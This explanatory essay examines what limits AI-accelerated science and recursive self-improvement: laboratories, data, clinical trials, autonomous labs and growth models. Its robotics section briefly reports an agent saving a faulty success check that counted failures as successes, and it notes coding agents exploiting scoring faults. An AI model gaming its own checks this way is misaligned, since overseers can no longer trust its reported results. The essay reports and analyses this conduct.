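The new algorithm changes nothing in practice yet. The best earlier method already had an exponent of about 0.39*n*. With logarithms to base 2, the shrinking part of the new formula is 0.97 for a million variables and still 0.49 for 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. So even if the unknown constant were one, the old method would be faster on any problem up to that size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the original paper's settings that the algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

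Complexity theory may also be a poor guide to what AI can do. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, and that P ≠ NP is compatible with programs that work well on the problems people care about. The theory describes the worst cases, and useful problems often have structure that makes them easier. Dietterich lists theorem proving as an intractable problem, yet AI systems proved hundreds of theorems in the autumn of 2026 without any general shortcut.

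The new results bear on Dietterich's second step. He mentioned the hope that people had already found all the shortcuts, or that the remaining ones would have little effect. AI systems have now found shortcuts that generations of experts had missed, so people had not found them all. The remaining ones may still have little effect, depending on whether any of them are useful.

### Whether the new mathematics makes AI training cheaper

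The most promising candidate is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the arithmetic in training a neural network. The ordinary method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about *n*³ multiplications. By 2024, mathematicians had proved that an exponent of about 2.3713 was enough. Six improvements since 2010 had together lowered it by only 0.0024. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI's October release lowered it to just above 2.25.

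For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, *n*³ is a trillion, while *n* to the power 2.25 is only a billion. But the second figure leaves out a constant factor, which was so large in earlier record-holding methods since 1990 that the ordinary method was faster on any matrix a computer could hold. A smaller exponent alone therefore does not make training faster.

In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results released on 6 October, but has no doubt that some of the ideas will prove useful once people understand them. This prediction about later work is plausible, since a proof often contains techniques that work elsewhere. Fortnow writes in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the 3-SAT algorithm will never beat the solvers that engineers use now.

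AI had already made training slightly faster. In 2025, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which writes programs and tests them, found a better way to split up a large matrix calculation used by the company's Gemini models. The calculation ran 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, so the calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of that time before. AlphaEvolve searched for code that ran faster on real chips, whereas a new exponent describes what happens as matrices grow without limit.

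### Why reasoning cannot choose between two theories

Suppose a biologist measures the area of a bacterial colony each hour, to within 0.2 square millimetres, and stops after two hours. One hypothesis is that every cell keeps dividing, so the area doubles every hour. The other is that only cells at the edge can grow, so the radius increases steadily and the area after *t* hours is (1 + *t*/2)².

| Hours | Measured area (mm²) | If every cell divides | If only the edge grows |
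|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | not measured | 64 | 16 |

Both hypotheses fit all three measurements, a problem philosophers call the underdetermination of theory by data. A more intelligent system could think of the two hypotheses sooner, calculate that their predictions differ fourfold by the sixth hour, and recommend measuring then. But it could not work out the result of that measurement from the three it has. Records of other colonies might make one hypothesis more likely, but those records are also observations, and this strain might behave differently.

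Even the new measurement might not settle the matter. If the colony covers 16 square millimetres after six hours, someone could still believe that every cell normally divides and suggest that the dish had dried out. According to the Duhem–Quine thesis, every prediction depends on background assumptions, such as the dish staying moist, so a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption was wrong.

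elsiejang1, in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, illustrates this with two planets. In the 1840s, Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's laws predicted. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan. That planet did not exist, and the fault lay in Newton's laws. The same reasoning had succeeded once and failed once, and nothing in the reasoning itself could have told the two cases apart.

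The debate about recursive self-improvement has the same difficulty. As elsiejang1 recounts, a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that people could hardly use evidence to tell in advance whether progress would be rapid or would plateau. If models struggle to use a mouse and keyboard, a sceptic can see a lasting bottleneck, while an optimist can blame poor software tools. If models automate more tasks, the sceptic can reply that those tasks were the easy ones.

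Underdetermination explains why science needs experiments better than Gödel's incompleteness theorems do, because it would limit even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time. The theorems imply that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some mathematical truths unproved. In *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, Duraisamy (2025) cites them to conclude that no purely computational system can discover all truths about nature. But the theorems are about mathematics, the field where AI has needed observation least.

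### What existing data and simulations can replace

A system that cannot make new observations may still learn a great deal from old ones. Duraisamy, who argues for experiments, accepts that people may have the raw data to answer profound questions but be unable to work through all the possible explanations. He thinks the main difficulty in particle physics is now managing complexity rather than getting enough data.

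Reasoning can sometimes draw new knowledge from existing observations. In 1915, Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit using measurements that astronomers had held for decades. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that laboratories had already determined and can predict many that no laboratory has examined. Software is an even clearer example, because the code contains all the information needed to find its flaws. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) reports that cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, had 9 disclosed security flaws in 2025 and 36 in roughly the first half of 2026. At least 15 of the 36 had some connection to AI.

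There is probably much more of this kind to find in old data, though nobody can know how much without looking. But old data answer only some questions. Relativity also predicted how far the Sun would bend starlight, and astronomers had to photograph an eclipse in 1919 to check that. Passive observation also leaves causes uncertain. If people who take a certain drug live longer, the drug may help them, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. Duraisamy argues that learning the effect of a change requires either making the change or having a reliable model of causes.

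A simulation can sometimes serve as that model. If physicists know the laws and have enough computing power, a simulation can replace many experiments, as in the quantum optics designs. Go is the extreme case, because the program can simulate the game exactly.

A simulation of the bacterial colony would be much less useful. The simulated colony will cover 64 square millimetres after six hours if the programmer assumes that every cell divides, but 16 if the programmer assumes that only the edge grows. Neither result is evidence about the real colony, because each simply follows from the programmer's assumption. Similarly, nobody could have discovered electromagnetic induction through simulation before Michael Faraday found it in the laboratory, because Maxwell's equations, which describe it, did not yet exist.

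Even where scientists know the laws, an exact calculation often takes too much computing, so they simplify it. The simplifications introduce biases, and scientists can only find out how large these are by measuring. Automated search makes the problem worse, because a system that tries a million designs in a faulty simulation will tend to pick those that benefit from its faults, just as coding agents exploit faults in a scoring method. A simulation can still reduce a million candidates to ten, but someone then has to build and test the ten, and how quickly they can do so depends on their laboratories and instruments.

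### AI research as an experimental science

AI research relies on experiments, but most of them can be run on a computer. Fortnow writes that nobody really knows why neural networks are as powerful as they are. Without a theory that explains this, researchers cannot deduce whether a new training method will help, so they have to train a network to find out.

An AI agent can write the code for a machine learning experiment, start the training run and read the result without a laboratory, so Dietterich's first three steps could all take place in a data centre. The agent would also be observing a real neural network rather than a simulation of one, even if the network is small and runs on a rented chip. AI agents are therefore much better placed to make their own observations in AI research than in biology or climate science.

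Researchers can't be sure that what they learn from small neural networks will hold for large ones. Two training methods may perform equally well on a small network and very differently on one a thousand times larger. A theory of how methods behave at different sizes narrows the choice, but researchers still have to confirm it with a large experiment, which requires expensive computing power.

Public records up to August 2026 suggest that AI had sped up this kind of discovery less than others. *How much has discovery accelerated?* finds a sharp rise in the discovery of software flaws and a probable rise in mathematics, but no clear change in seven long-running measures of algorithmic progress. One of these measures is a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time. AI systems had made five of the improvements in that contest, but those five accounted for only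 a small share of the total gain. In another contest, for training an image classifier, an AI system cut the record time by about 23 per cent, which is not unusual by historical standards.

These records end before the autumn's results, which surpassed one of them, the exponent for matrix multiplication. They also omit any discoveries AI companies have kept private. The difference between fields may just reflect spending on the use of AI in each, since companies and governments have strong reasons to pay for finding security flaws. Another possible reason is that checking a new training method takes far more computing power than checking a proof.

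## How laboratories, instruments and waiting time limit discovery

An AI agent can often test a hypothesis about neural networks within hours on rented chips. Most other sciences need a laboratory, a hospital or a field site, and their speed depends on what delays the next observation. The instrument needed may not exist yet, or it may be scarce. The process under study may take years. A laboratory may also have all the equipment but lack know-how that nobody has written down. Greater intelligence helps with all four limits, but with some more than others.

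### Four limits on observation

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that particle physicists have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. He doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, unless they got a bigger accelerator built sooner. Cell biologists are also limited by what they can measure. The bacterium *E. coli* has about 4,400 protein-coding genes, and current methods measure only a tiny fraction of its molecules at a time, according to McCarty in *Levers for Biological Progress*. Most of these methods also produce snapshots, so biologists can't follow how the cell changes.

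Intelligence can help a great deal when an instrument is missing, because somebody has to invent it. Amodei estimates that major discoveries, made about once a year and often new ways to measure or alter living things, drive more than half of all progress in biology. He thinks a shortage of talented people has held these discoveries back. His example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn into a tool for editing genes. However, biologists only showed by experiment in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses, so some of the delay was laboratory work.

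Laboratory experiments are scarce mostly because they require money and machines. To test a protein designed on a computer, a laboratory first has to buy the DNA that codes for it. McCarty estimates that DNA costs about $0.10 per letter, down from $20 in 2000 but no lower than in 2020. A protein of 1,000 amino acids needs 3,000 letters, or about $300 of DNA. A program could propose a million such proteins, but the DNA to test them all would cost $300 million. A better program could reduce this cost by proposing fewer proteins that don't work.

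Money doesn't help much when the process being studied is slow. *E. coli* divides about every 20 minutes at best and human cells about once a day, while Alzheimer's disease develops over decades. A second laboratory can double the number of cultures, but it can't make them grow faster.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, gives an extreme case in a 2026 essay titled *2023*. He imagines a dry planet that is about to get rain, and asks exactly where its rivers and lakes will be in 50 years. He argues that no calculation could give the answer sooner than waiting would, a property that the scientist Stephen Wolfram calls computational irreducibility. Approximate answers can come sooner, which is why forecasters can usefully predict next week's weather. But errors in a forecast grow over time. If they double every two days, halving the error in today's measurements extends a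 useful forecast by only two days. Calculation can therefore replace some waiting, but not an unlimited amount.

Tacit knowledge, or know-how that people have not written down, is the hardest of the four limits to see from outside. Ball's example is TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced AI chips. Taiwanese law forbids publishing some of what TSMC knows. Ball also argues that no single employee knows everything the company can do, because some of that knowledge exists only in how its people work together. An AI could not learn either kind of knowledge by reading the whole internet.

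Small physical faults can delay laboratory work for months. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose laboratory spent six months finding out why a project kept failing. A chemical from a rubber gasket was leaking into the cell cultures and disrupting a reaction. Rodriques concludes that people will still be needed in the laboratory until a robot can pick up a dish and notice an oily film that should not be there.

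Ball goes further and claims that some of TSMC's knowledge cannot be written down. But new employees still learn some of it by working alongside people who have it. An AI with access to the factory's sensors, records and staff might learn it too, although it would need the company's permission and many production runs.

### Two records that took decades to build

AlphaFold could not have learned to predict protein shapes without the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists founded in 1971 with seven structures. By 2020, when AlphaFold 2 came close to laboratory accuracy on many proteins, the archive held about 170,000. A single crystallography experiment, the usual way to determine a structure, can take months and cost thousands of dollars, according to Duraisamy. Even at one month each, determining 170,000 structures one after another would take about 14,000 years. Laboratories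 around the world did it in half a century by working in parallel.

AlphaFold learned from these structures how a protein's sequence of amino acids determines its shape. It also relied on huge databases of sequences from many species, because parts of a protein that change together during evolution often touch each other. Amodei notes that AlphaFold did much better than decades of carefully designed physics models, so the archive was important to its success. Experimental structures also made the result believable, because researchers tested AlphaFold on newly determined ones that were not in its training data.

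AI weather models depend on a similar record. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has combined past readings from ground stations, balloons, ships, aircraft and satellites into an hourly reconstruction of the atmosphere going back to 1940. A conventional physics model fills the gaps between the readings. Google DeepMind's GraphCast trained on 39 years of this record, from 1979 to 2017, and can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute. Each forecast starts from a recent estimate of the state of the atmosphere, so weather services have to keep taking measurements.

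More money might have sped up the protein archive, but it could not have sped up the weather record as much. Ten times as many weather stations would have recorded more places but not more years. El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every two to seven years, occurred only about ten times in GraphCast's training period. Any model that learns about El Niño from observations has only those few examples, however intelligent it is.

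Most of science has no comparable archive. McCarty writes that nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene inserted into *E. coli* will produce a working protein. AI may also be drawing scientists away from questions with little data. cpwalker's *A Second Industrial Enlightenment* cites research finding that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that the range of topics shrinks by nearly 5 per cent. This is only suggestive, because scientists who adopt AI may differ from those who don't. It fits the two successes, though, which both came in fields where other people had already spent decades collecting data.

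### Amodei's limiting factors

Amodei borrows a question from economics. An air force with too few planes gains little from more pilots, so what would be in short supply if intelligence were plentiful? He lists five factors:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals, hardware and people respond only so fast, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Some questions need data that nobody has.
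- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly better than people can now.
- Laws, habits and the need to avoid harming people rule out many shortcuts.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

He applies the list to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that it could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. He is very sceptical that it could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments and new equipment need a certain number of rounds, and too many things would have to work the first time. Over longer periods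 he expects intelligence to find ways around most of the limits, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what now requires experiments on animals.

Some critics think that Dario Amodei underestimates AI. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid the bottlenecks he describes. Another comment on the essay argues that human-like robots could make experiments at least ten times faster than working through people. That is plausible when most of an experiment is moving liquids around, but not when most of it is waiting for cells to grow.

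McCarty, by contrast, thinks biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before they could make full use of a very powerful AI. Copying DNA and inserting it into cells, for example, takes up to a week, partly because the usual method grows the DNA inside *E. coli*. Biologists could instead use *Vibrio natriegens*, a faster-growing bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or a method without living cells, which would avoid the wait for cells to grow. McCarty estimates that such changes could save a day or two per experiment.

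The sharpest disagreement is about clinical trials. In a February 2026 interview, Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. Osteoporosis, which weakens bones, has an unusually good animal model, and 83.7 per cent of its final-stage trials succeed, compared with 57.8 per cent across all diseases. These trials still enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion. Fractures are rare, so researchers have to wait for enough to occur to show that the drug prevents them. Only two candidate osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development.

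Amodei argues that many trials are slow because most drugs barely work, so detecting their effects takes a huge study. By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 in nine months. A drug with a large effect needs fewer patients, but its trial is short only if the outcome also happens soon. COVID-19 infections accumulated within weeks, while fractures take years. Doctors can sometimes measure something that changes earlier, such as bone density, but Teslo reports that qualifying it as a substitute for fractures in trials took 12 years. She blames scattered data, weak funding and slow regulation, not a lack of scientific ability.

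Amodei's basic view has not changed since his 2024 essay, which already gave the figure of about one year for a drug. His 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, repeats the earlier definition of powerful AI. According to cpwalker, Amodei said in February 2026 that he was 90 per cent confident of having the "country of geniuses" within ten years. He attributed the remaining doubt to outside disruption, such as a geopolitical crisis, and to the possibility that skills learned on checkable tasks won't fully carry over to others. Both doubts concern whether the AI will arrive, not how fast laboratories could use it. cpwalker objects that Amodei also neglects institutions, such as the arrangements that decide who can see data and whether scientists report their failures.

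### A ten-year project

Suppose, for illustration, that a research project takes ten years, with two spent on thinking and eight on experiments and waiting. If AI reduces the thinking time to zero, the project still takes eight years, so it is only 1.25 times as fast, however intelligent the AI is.

AI can do more if it changes the experiments. Suppose the eight years consist of 16 six-month experiments, run one after another. Suppose also that, in every row of the table after the first, thinking takes no time.

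| Change to the experiments | Project length | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original project, with two years of thinking | 10 years | 1 |
| None | 8 years | 1.25 |
| Only 8 experiments needed | 4 years | 2.5 |
| All 16 run, four at a time | 2 years | 5 |
| All 16 run in sequence, with an instrument that gives results in one month | 16 months | 7.5 |
| 8 experiments, four at a time, one month each | 2 months | 60 |

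The gains multiply because each change affects a different part of the total, but each has its own conditions. Running fewer experiments requires better predictions about which ones will be informative. Running four at a time takes four sets of equipment, and none of the four can depend on the results of the others. A faster instrument may take years to build.

One unavoidable delay can cancel most of the gain. If three of the eight years are a single trial that has to follow patients for that long, the ten-year project can never be more than 10/3, or about 3.3, times as fast, however fast the other experiments become. Better drug design would still help by raising the share of drugs that succeed in clinical trials, which is only about one in ten. Doubling that share would halve the number of drugs a company has to test for each success, but it would not shorten the trial of the drug that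 works.

A field can also speed up without any of its projects getting shorter. If AI lets biologists run ten times as many eight-year projects at once, they will eventually make ten times as many discoveries a year, but the first results will still take eight years. Amodei's tenfold estimate relies partly on such parallel work, since he thinks many important discoveries do not depend on one another. Recursive self-improvement benefits less from parallel work when each improvement must be in place before work on the next can begin.

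### Laboratories that run themselves

Autonomous laboratories try to combine several of these changes. Robots run the experiments, software interprets the results, and an AI system chooses what to try next. The best-known early example is the A-Lab, which the University of California, Berkeley, runs with Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and scan the products with X-rays. In 2023, its team reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made 41 of the 58 new materials it attempted over 17 days.

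Outside chemists then re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that its software had misread many of the X-ray patterns. Many of the products were probably known compounds in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal, a possibility that the predictions had not accounted for. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the paper was eventually corrected. The robots had made powders very quickly, but the system's check on what it had made was unreliable, so running such a laboratory faster would only produce more doubtful claims.

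According to Sisson, the A-Lab now works through rounds of experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Confirmed discoveries need not increase at the same rate. People still set the direction of research, decide what to test, and improve the machines. When a rack jams or an ingredient runs out at night, the laboratory alerts a graduate student, who can look through its cameras and try to fix the problem remotely.

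The best-documented result since then comes from OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company whose laboratory customers can control remotely. They connected GPT-5 to the laboratory to find cheaper ways of making protein by cell-free synthesis, which uses the working parts of cells in a solution rather than living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, robots mixed and incubated the samples, and the model used the measurements to plan the next batch. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram fell by 40 per cent compared with the best previous method, and that each litre yielded 27 per cent more protein.

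R&D World puts the total at 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day, with little human intervention. People had chosen the goal, the production method and the protein, and had built the laboratory. The protein glows, so an instrument could measure the amount in each sample from its light. The task suited an autonomous laboratory very well because thousands of experiments could run in parallel and each soon gave a clear number. Automation had removed the shortage of labour, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* notes that at this scale the cost of the chemicals becomes the limiting factor.

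Other systems choose more of their own questions. In September 2026, *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter*, from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, described an updated version of the university's robot scientist, Eve, which identifies questions about yeast, proposes experiments and uses the results to revise its knowledge. Its designers chose yeast, which biologists have studied for a very long time, so Eve could start with knowledge of its genome and metabolism and a large body of earlier research. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Autonomous scientific discovery* and expect people to remain central to framing problems, judging results and taking responsibility for them.

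Building these laboratories also takes time. The University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium has more than 100 researchers and 50 self-driving laboratories, but its *Impact Report* describes it as still in the build phase after three years of a seven-year grant. One company that grew out of the consortium reportedly finds new fluids for cooling data centres about 100 times faster than conventional methods do. If the fluids work well in practice, they would create a small physical feedback loop in which AI helps to improve the equipment that runs AI.

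### Robots that improve through practice

Laboratories might depend much less on people if robots could improve themselves as software agents do. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, an October 2026 review by Luo, Bai and colleagues, describes many robots that get better at tasks through practice, and some whose experience speeds up later learning. For example, one method that carries small networks over from task to task cut the training time for later tasks on real robots by 31 to 68.5 per cent.

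No physical study appears to have isolated a recursive gain, which would require showing that improving the part of the system that makes improvements leads to better improvements in the next round. Researchers can make this comparison more easily in software, as they did with the Darwin Gödel Machine. In robotics, testing each version takes machine time and supervision and wears the equipment. Restoring the old software also doesn't repair physical damage, such as a broken gripper.

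Luo and colleagues give several reasons why a robot's gains stop compounding. Like a language model, a robot learns little from tasks it has already mastered, such as grasping a familiar cup. Its internal model of the world can also fall behind its new behaviour. In one system, prolonged training inside such a model kept raising the reward predicted by the model while the real robot's success rate fell.

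The check on success can fail in the same way. A sensor that detects whether an object has left the table is useful while the robot keeps missing, but it won't detect the damage when a stronger robot lifts the object and crushes it. In one simulated experiment, an agent saved a faulty success check. The check counted 699 later attempts as successes, but 91 per cent of them were failures. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, compared with 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two similar runs without the check.

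Fixing one part can also expose a weakness in another. In a simulated study of 123 rounds of learning, a robot's changes kept passing their tests, but it never learned its assigned task. Its perception could not represent a relation between objects that the task required, and most of its learning went into the first step of a long sequence.

Even a useful improvement may not last long enough to save as much time as it took to develop. Suppose engineers spend 100 hours of robot time on a system that resets the workspace after each attempt. The system saves three hours per task but needs one hour of maintenance per task, so it takes 50 tasks to recover those 100 hours. If the laboratory changes the gripper after 40 tasks and the system no longer works, the net loss is 20 hours. Luo and colleagues propose this kind of calculation as a design rule, but the studies they reviewed did not include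 it.

Adding robots speeds up learning, but less than proportionally. In one experiment, increasing the number of robots from one to eight, each with its own coding agent, cut the time needed to learn a pushing task from about five hours to two, a speedup of about 2.5 times. Each robot also spent more of its time idle, and the agents' use of text tokens grew faster than the number of robots.

Sometimes, however, the main limit is the AI model's thinking time rather than physical speed. When GPT-6 Astra controlled a humanoid robot in an evaluation that Luo and colleagues describe, the model's deliberation took up about 90 per cent of each run, and one attempt to handle an object took more than an hour. This is almost the reverse of the ten-year project. If the model could think instantly, the runs would be about ten times as fast, and the robot's movements would then limit the speed.

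## When improvement accelerates and why capabilities can grow at different rates

Slow experiments and scarce instruments limit how quickly one field can advance, but whether AI progress as a whole speeds up from year to year depends on how much each improvement adds to the search for the next one. Cunningham and colleagues model this, starting with a single loop and then adding AI.

### Ideas and the search for more ideas

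Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. Each discovery that raises *A* may help later ones by making experiments quicker, as a good testing tool does, but it also leaves one fewer easy discovery to make. The elasticity of discovery with respect to *A* combines these two effects and determines how growth changes when *A* doubles.

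| Elasticity | Speed of discovery after *A* doubles | Yearly growth of *A*, if it was 10% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as fast | 7% |
| 1 | 2 times as fast | 10% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as fast | 14% |

When *A* doubles, discovery must also become twice as fast to keep growth at 10 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.5, researchers add more to *A* each year than the year before, but its percentage growth rate still falls.

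The elasticity seems to be low in most industries. According to Cunningham and colleagues, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, found that it is well below one in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. Steady growth in these industries therefore takes ever more research. At an elasticity of 0.5, a field needs about 1.4 times as many researchers each time *A* doubles to keep growing at the same rate, if discovery is proportional to their number. So steady growth doesn't show that ideas are as easy to find as they used to be. Studies of software and AI algorithms have also found this direct effect too weak to produce acceleration by itself.

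### Adding AI to the loop

AI opens a second route from old discoveries to new ones. Better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same chips, and the more capable model helps to find better algorithms. The strength of this route is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1 per cent rise in *A* raises capability by 0.8 per cent, and that a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5 per cent. Then a 1 per cent rise in *A* speeds up discovery by 0.4 per cent through AI. Progress accelerates if

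direct elasticity + (effect of *A* on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1.

With a direct elasticity of 0.5, the total is 0.9 and growth still slows down. If AI becomes more useful in research, so that the last effect rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the total becomes 1.1 and growth accelerates, although neither route would be strong enough to cause this alone.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* starts from a standard economic equation to show how cheaper AI alone could push the total above one. In a simplified form, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) has

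d*A*/d*t* = *L*ᵃ*A*ᵇ,

where *L* is the number of researchers and *b* is the direct elasticity. The exponent *a* measures how much extra researchers help, and is usually below one because they duplicate each other's work. Now suppose that AI systems can do everything the researchers do, and that they run on a fixed stock of chips, *K*. Doubling the efficiency of the AI doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so *L* = *KA* and the equation becomes

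d*A*/d*t* = *K*ᵃ*A*ᵃ⁺ᵇ.

The total elasticity is now *a* + *b*. If *b* is 0.5, improvement accelerates whenever *a* is above 0.5, even though ideas are getting harder to find. The AI researchers in this example become cheaper but not smarter, so it gives a rough lower bound on what full automation might do.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a reproduction number to derive a closely related condition. The number is the gain that returns through AI research divided by the rate at which further progress becomes harder. If it is above one, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below one they die away. In the simplest version of his model, doubling a company's research budget makes progress faster without changing this number, so rapid progress is poor evidence that a loop sustains itself. A self-sustaining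 loop can also be hard to recognise, because one that has only just crossed the threshold hardly speeds up at first. With a total elasticity of 1.1, growth of 10 per cent a year rises only to 10.7 per cent by the time *A* has doubled.

Burtsev also shows that companies can cross the threshold together when none of them could alone. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to further improvements worth 0.7 of the original at that company and 0.4 at its rival, which copies what it can. The total across the pair is 1.1, although each company's own figure is only 0.7. An estimate based on one company's internal records could miss that the pair has crossed the threshold.

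A company needs months to test an improvement, train a new model and put that model to work, but these equations mostly treat the improvement as useful as soon as somebody finds it. Burtsev calculates that, however much research a company does, the effect of an improvement can't multiply by more than the reproduction number in each cycle. With a number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, it grows by at most half every six months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes the same point about growth to infinity. If every round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, so capability stays finite however large the gains.

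### Narrow and broad capabilities

The model so far treats capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues also give a version that separates narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms, from broad capability. Of the two, only narrow capability affects whether algorithmic progress accelerates, so algorithmic progress could accelerate even if broad capability did not.

Better algorithms still raise broad capability, but the size of the gain can change. The pass-through is the percentage by which broad capability rises when *A* rises by 1 per cent. Suppose *A* first grows by 10 per cent a year with a pass-through of 0.5, so broad capability grows by about 5 per cent a year. If *A* later grows by 40 per cent a year but the pass-through has fallen to 0.1, broad capability grows by only about 3 per cent a year, even though algorithms are improving four times as fast.

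For broad capability to accelerate, the pass-through must not fall faster than the growth of *A* rises. Economists call the percentage change in an elasticity, when *A* rises by 1 per cent, a superelasticity. The condition is

total elasticity for algorithms + superelasticity of the pass-through > 1.

If the total elasticity is 1.3, each 1 per cent rise in *A* raises *A*'s growth rate by 0.3 per cent. If the same rise also cuts the pass-through by 0.5 per cent, the growth rate of broad capability falls by 0.2 per cent. The two elasticities sum to 1.3 − 0.5 = 0.8, which is below one, so the growth of broad capability slows even while algorithmic progress accelerates.

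Missing data could lower the pass-through. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, so ordinary scaling might be enough to make AI superhuman at improving algorithms. It might not be enough for managing a hospital ward, where a better training method can get more out of the available records but can't supply data that was never recorded.

The evidence on this point is thin. General benchmark scores have risen smoothly with training compute over many orders of magnitude, and Cunningham and colleagues take this as a reason to think the superelasticity is close to zero. But the worry is mostly about skills that benchmarks don't measure. They also call their clean division a strong simplification. Mathematics and most programming, like algorithm optimisation, are easy to check, so a narrow acceleration would probably speed up progress in them too. A narrow system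 optimised only to raise a score might also discover a method that lets models learn efficiently while in use. Broad capability could then catch up quickly.

### Growth spurts

Algorithms themselves have parts that AI may improve at different rates. Suppose that producing a model takes two steps, that each step costs one unit of computing power, and that AI can improve only the second. If *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two steps, the costs add up, so overall efficiency is given by

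1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

| *A*₂ (with *A*₁ = 1) | Total cost | Overall efficiency *A* | Effect on *A* of a further 1% rise in *A*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.33% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 0.91 | 0.09% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.01% |

Improving the second step a hundredfold doesn't quite double overall efficiency, and most of the gain comes from the first tenfold improvement. *A* can never exceed one unless the first step also improves.

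The last column is one of the elasticities around the AI loop, so the loop weakens as *A*₂ rises. It might be strong enough to sustain itself at the start but far too weak by the end. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They think AI is very likely to produce some growth spurts, because it will help more with some parts of model training than with others. A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. For example, a kernel that already runs at half its possible efficiency can at most double that efficiency.

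A spurt that stalls can also resume. If AI then learns to improve the first step a hundredfold too, overall efficiency rises from 0.99 to 50. No one could have predicted from overall efficiency alone whether the stall would last, because that depends on how much AI can improve the first step.

### Estimating the strength of the loop

To estimate where AI companies stand, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition into three numbers whose product must exceed one:

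return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1.

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which covers people, experimental compute and the inference compute that research agents use. Assuming both have tripled each year, the return is about 1. This estimate already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because that has reduced the efficiency gains from the same effort.

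The calculation measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Comparing models shows that doubling the computing power used for training adds about 4.5 points to the score. The calculation assumes that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds the same amount.

With these values, the product exceeds one if the remaining number is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to add more than about 15 per cent to research effort.

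The same threshold follows from considering a one-point gain in a model's score. Achieving that gain through algorithms alone requires algorithms that are about 15 per cent more efficient. The easier ideas are then gone, so keeping progress going at the same percentage rate takes about 15 per cent more research effort. If the better model supplies that much extra effort, progress continues at the same rate, and any more makes it faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if adopting the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

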